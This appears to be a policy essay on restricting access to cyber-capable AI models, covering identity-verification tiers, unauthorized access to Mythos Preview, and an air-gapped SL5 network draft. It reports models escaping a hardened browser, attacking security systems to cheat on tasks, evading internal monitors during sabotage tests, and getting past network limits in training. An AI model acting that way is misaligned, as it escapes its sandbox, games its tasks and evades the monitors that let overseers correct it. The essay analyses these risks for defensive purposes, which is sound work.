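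The limited release also failed to keep out unauthorized users. A small group that communicated through a private channel on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed the model's address. The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later.

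Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter checks on partners would not have helped, because the group did not get in through a partner. A separate login for the model, not covered by the contractor's access, would probably have stopped the group.

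A list of selected customers can also include many people. In October, Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing to an access tier that allows up to 25 users per organisation. Two hundred organisations could then have 5,000 users. If each user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or having it stolen, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99%. With 50 organisations, it is 71%. The harm then depends on how quickly the provider notices and closes the account.

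### Astra was public, but not all of it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public and restricted only some of its capabilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. When experts tested Astra, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

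At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly, with stricter refusals for users it had flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once 59% of the time, and past Sol's more than 99% of the time. These figures don't estimate how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate filters and account monitoring. They do show that a model with a high refusal rate still needs other safeguards that can detect users who keep trying.

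OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. When a monitor flags the model for possibly exceeding its authority, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action, but a task sent through the API stops. A company that runs long automated jobs overnight therefore loses more availability than a person using ChatGPT.

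OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced abilities to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers in its programme for security professionals, but its later rules are tighter than that plan suggested. Its current guide keeps Astra's standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also has approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case, and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red. Blue does reduce refusals on the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models. OpenAI thus applies stricter checks to more capable models, so a customer with unchanged credentials may lose permissions by upgrading to a newer one.

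### Can a provider tell a defender from an attacker?

OpenAI and Anthropic started with different approaches to access but now rely on similar checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in April to put less effort into restricting what models can do and more into verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic started with a few dozen organisations, then in October introduced three tiers that anyone in the right line of work can apply for. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

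| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

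An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its work. For Red Team Access, it must also declare that it uses background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections, and provide evidence that it does security testing. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

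These checks should make mass-produced accounts much more expensive. An operation like Moonshot's alleged one, with 5,380 accounts, would need thousands of faces and documents. The checks are weaker against someone who needs only one account. A testing firm can meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access with a recent credit for discovering a software flaw, which a capable criminal group could earn honestly. A smaller firm without such a credit needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a sample of its work. Anthropic may still refuse an applicant who has all of this, but a state intelligence service could prepare a convincing front company or recruit an employee at a real one.

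Neither company's guide gives an error rate for its checks, so it is hard to say how well they work. It is easier to calculate how well they need to work, by comparing what the public and restricted models can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

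Suppose 100 criminal groups each send 1,000 such requests. With the public model, they get 1,500 answers in total. If the identity check wrongly admits ten of the groups to GPT-5.6-Cyber, those ten get 9,500 answers and the other ninety get 1,350 from the public model. The total is then 10,850, about seven times as many. With no check, all the groups could use the permissive model and would get 95,000 answers. A check that stops nine criminals in ten is far better than none, but offering the permissive model still adds considerable danger. The test used OpenAI's own requests, and real criminals would disguise theirs, so the true ratio could be quite different.

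The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, changes little for the most sensitive work. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of the requests with Blue, which removes the separate filters around the model but not the model's own refusals. A provider can therefore use Blue to help many defenders with ordinary tasks at little extra risk, and keep the strictest checks for the few who write exploits.

An account can be stolen at any time after its owner passes an identity check. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier no longer allows long-lived keys. Short-lived keys would have helped in Permiso's decoy case, because heavy use of the published key began about 40 days after it appeared. They would have helped METR less, because the attacker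 had a way back into the researcher's machine and could have collected each new key.

Some of the controls reduce availability for honest customers. In the two higher tiers, if an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. An administrator who adds one colleague too many during an incident could therefore cut off the whole response team. Anthropic also requires enrolled customers to let it retain their data, unless they have an exemption. A hospital investigating a break-in without an exemption would therefore leave a record of its weaknesses with another company.

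### A network with no public side

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes furthest in separating the most capable models from outsiders. The outer of its two layers, the SL5 Network, supports development, training and internal use, and has no publicly accessible components. It can still link several buildings, such as a data centre and a research office in San Francisco, over long-distance lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one brand does not expose the traffic.

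That network contains the weight enclaves, which are sealed off from the rest of it. The draft caps the data that can leave them. Anything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and inference, runs in an enclave. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only tested and signed software. A model in an enclave can propose a research experiment, but the experiment runs in a confined environment in the outer layer, where staff may use code that has not been fully reviewed. This lets researchers try new ideas quickly without giving that code access to the weights.

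An air gap alone would not stop a state that can eavesdrop through walls, so the draft adapts US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Staff can reach the network only from sealed rooms with radio shielding and generally no windows. Wireless devices are forbidden, and repair technicians without the highest clearance must have an escort at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues are less confident in their draft about data that has to come in from outside. An attacker can plant text in training data that makes a model misbehave later. They propose holding all external data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing suspicious items, but they admit that existing detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether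 any long-distance line can withstand an attack by a state. An air-gapped developer could therefore still lose its weights through an insider or a compromised line.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029, rather than move to such a network today. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on preparations that take years, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. In the earlier example, a thief needed 42 days, far less than six months, to send out a compressed model through ordinary responses, so companies would have to decide to activate SL5 well before anyone saw signs of a theft.

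Restricting a model to internal use doesn't make it harmless to outsiders. The agent that got past OpenAI's network limits in September was in a training run, not on a public endpoint. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a separate danger that also applies to internal use. It built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. The SL5 draft counts such a model as a form of insider and leaves measures specific to it for a later version.

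### What if customers still pay the bills?

A company can give up its public endpoints only if it can do without the income from them. The SL5 draft assumes that, as a developer approaches fully automated AI research, a frontier model's economic value comes increasingly from internal research, "more so than from serving the model to customers". As evidence, it notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028 and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be one or two years from building its own successor.

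Both statements are forecasts about what AI will be able to do, and the speakers run companies that benefit from high expectations. Even if the forecasts are right, the company would not necessarily be able to stop selling. Internal research has to produce something valuable before it pays for electricity and chips. That could be a better model, but if the company keeps that model internal too, the income has to come from somewhere else, such as drugs, licences or investors.

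So far, the companies behave as if serving customers matters a lot. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview after the free credits, and $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. A company that expected to withdraw its best models from sale would have less reason to cut their price by two-thirds. However, this evidence is from 2026, and the draft's assumption is about a later stage.

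If the premise is wrong, a developer that adopts SL5 for its best model gives up income that a less careful rival can collect. Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year and the new model would add 20%. Keeping the model internal for six months would then cost $1 billion in revenue. If that lowers the chance of theft in that time by two percentage points, the delay pays for itself only if a theft would do at least $50 billion of damage. A stolen model that can attack power grids might well do more damage than that, but much of it would fall on other people. The company therefore has too little reason to wait, which is an argument for government funding or rules rather than relying on companies to act voluntarily.

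The draft also leaves each organisation to decide which models are capable enough to need SL5. A company that depends on customers will be tempted to set the threshold just above the models it currently sells. A more defensible option is to keep its newest model in the enclave and serve a weaker one on ordinary machines, since the draft allows lower-risk models outside the enclaves. The public endpoint would then expose only the weaker model's weights, which are not the ones a state wants most.

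Preparing would make sense even if the premise turned out to be wrong, because a company can't build a shielded data centre in six months. The preparations cost money, but the company can keep serving customers in the meantime.

### What would the isolation cost inside the company?

RAND's 2026 study gives some idea of how much such protection would change daily work, though it looked at research techniques rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that a company could probably reach the third of their five security levels and still look like an ordinary company. Reaching the top two would probably change how it operates. Researchers might have to work in separate shielded compartments, be vetted to government standards, and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to. Some of this might be impossible without the government's help.

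The restrictions should be less severe for weights alone, since a company can keep those in one place. RAND considers it reasonable to protect weights at a higher level than techniques, for instance weights at level 4 and techniques at level 2. But a developer whose value comes from internal AI research, as the SL5 draft supposes, has more secrets in the research itself. The restrictions would then reduce productivity most in the situation SL5 is meant for. A developer might also lose researchers to competitors that let them publish and travel.

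Confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights, fourth and eighth in the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, could make it safer to leave a model on a public endpoint because both can protect the weights while the model serves customers. Removing models from public networks is not among the ranking's ten priorities, but that doesn't mean the experts opposed it, since the list covers projects for the whole field and not rules for individual companies. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft by states first, which suggests that they did not expect engineering alone to solve the problem.

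Neither hardware measure ranked among the six most cost-effective priorities. Cheaper projects, such as a shared library of security tools, ranked higher. A tamper-proof module also wouldn't stop a customer from asking the model for an exploit, so companies would need both the module and identity checks.

### Who is left outside?

Wide access also lets defenders use the model to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI argues that attackers will soon have such tools anyway, so it is better to equip as many trusted defenders as possible now. A study cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $200 million to train today would cost $25 million in two years. Restricting a model therefore only delays others from gaining its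 abilities.

The 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing are good evidence that defenders can use such a model, but they don't show that everyone needs access. About 50 organisations found them, an average of roughly 200 each in less than two months. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs the update. For widely used software, giving its maintainers access may achieve most of the benefit.

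When only one organisation uses a piece of software, its own staff have to find the flaws. A regional hospital, for example, may have a booking system that no large company will ever examine. Its staff can use a public model for ordinary code review, but the model may refuse anything closer to an attack. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders have encountered such refusals across the leading models. The hospital can apply for a verified tier, but an independent researcher who helps it can't apply for the highest tiers at either company.

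Restricting access also gives the two companies power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets access can find flaws its competitors miss and win their customers. The AI companies earn money from granting access, so they have a reason to admit large buyers first, although OpenAI says that a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. The US government also helps review applications for Anthropic's top tier, so a European grid operator that needs this tier to test its own systems depends on a review by a foreign government.

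An outside body could decide who qualifies for access, so that the company selling it doesn't make that decision. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing, though it did not propose handing over its customer checks. The outside body would need applicants' identity documents and descriptions of their defences, which would make it a target for attackers.

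A short period of selected access followed by a filtered public release, as with Mythos Preview and Fable 5, seems a reasonable compromise for limiting misuse. It gives the maintainers of important software a head start and ends before the privilege becomes permanent. How long it should last depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws the model finds. If a typical fix takes 13 weeks to write and reach most users, a flaw that a partner discovers in the fifth week stays open until the 18th. Anthropic's nine weeks would then have been too short for nearly everything its partners found, and the public model's filters would have had to protect those systems until the fixes arrived.
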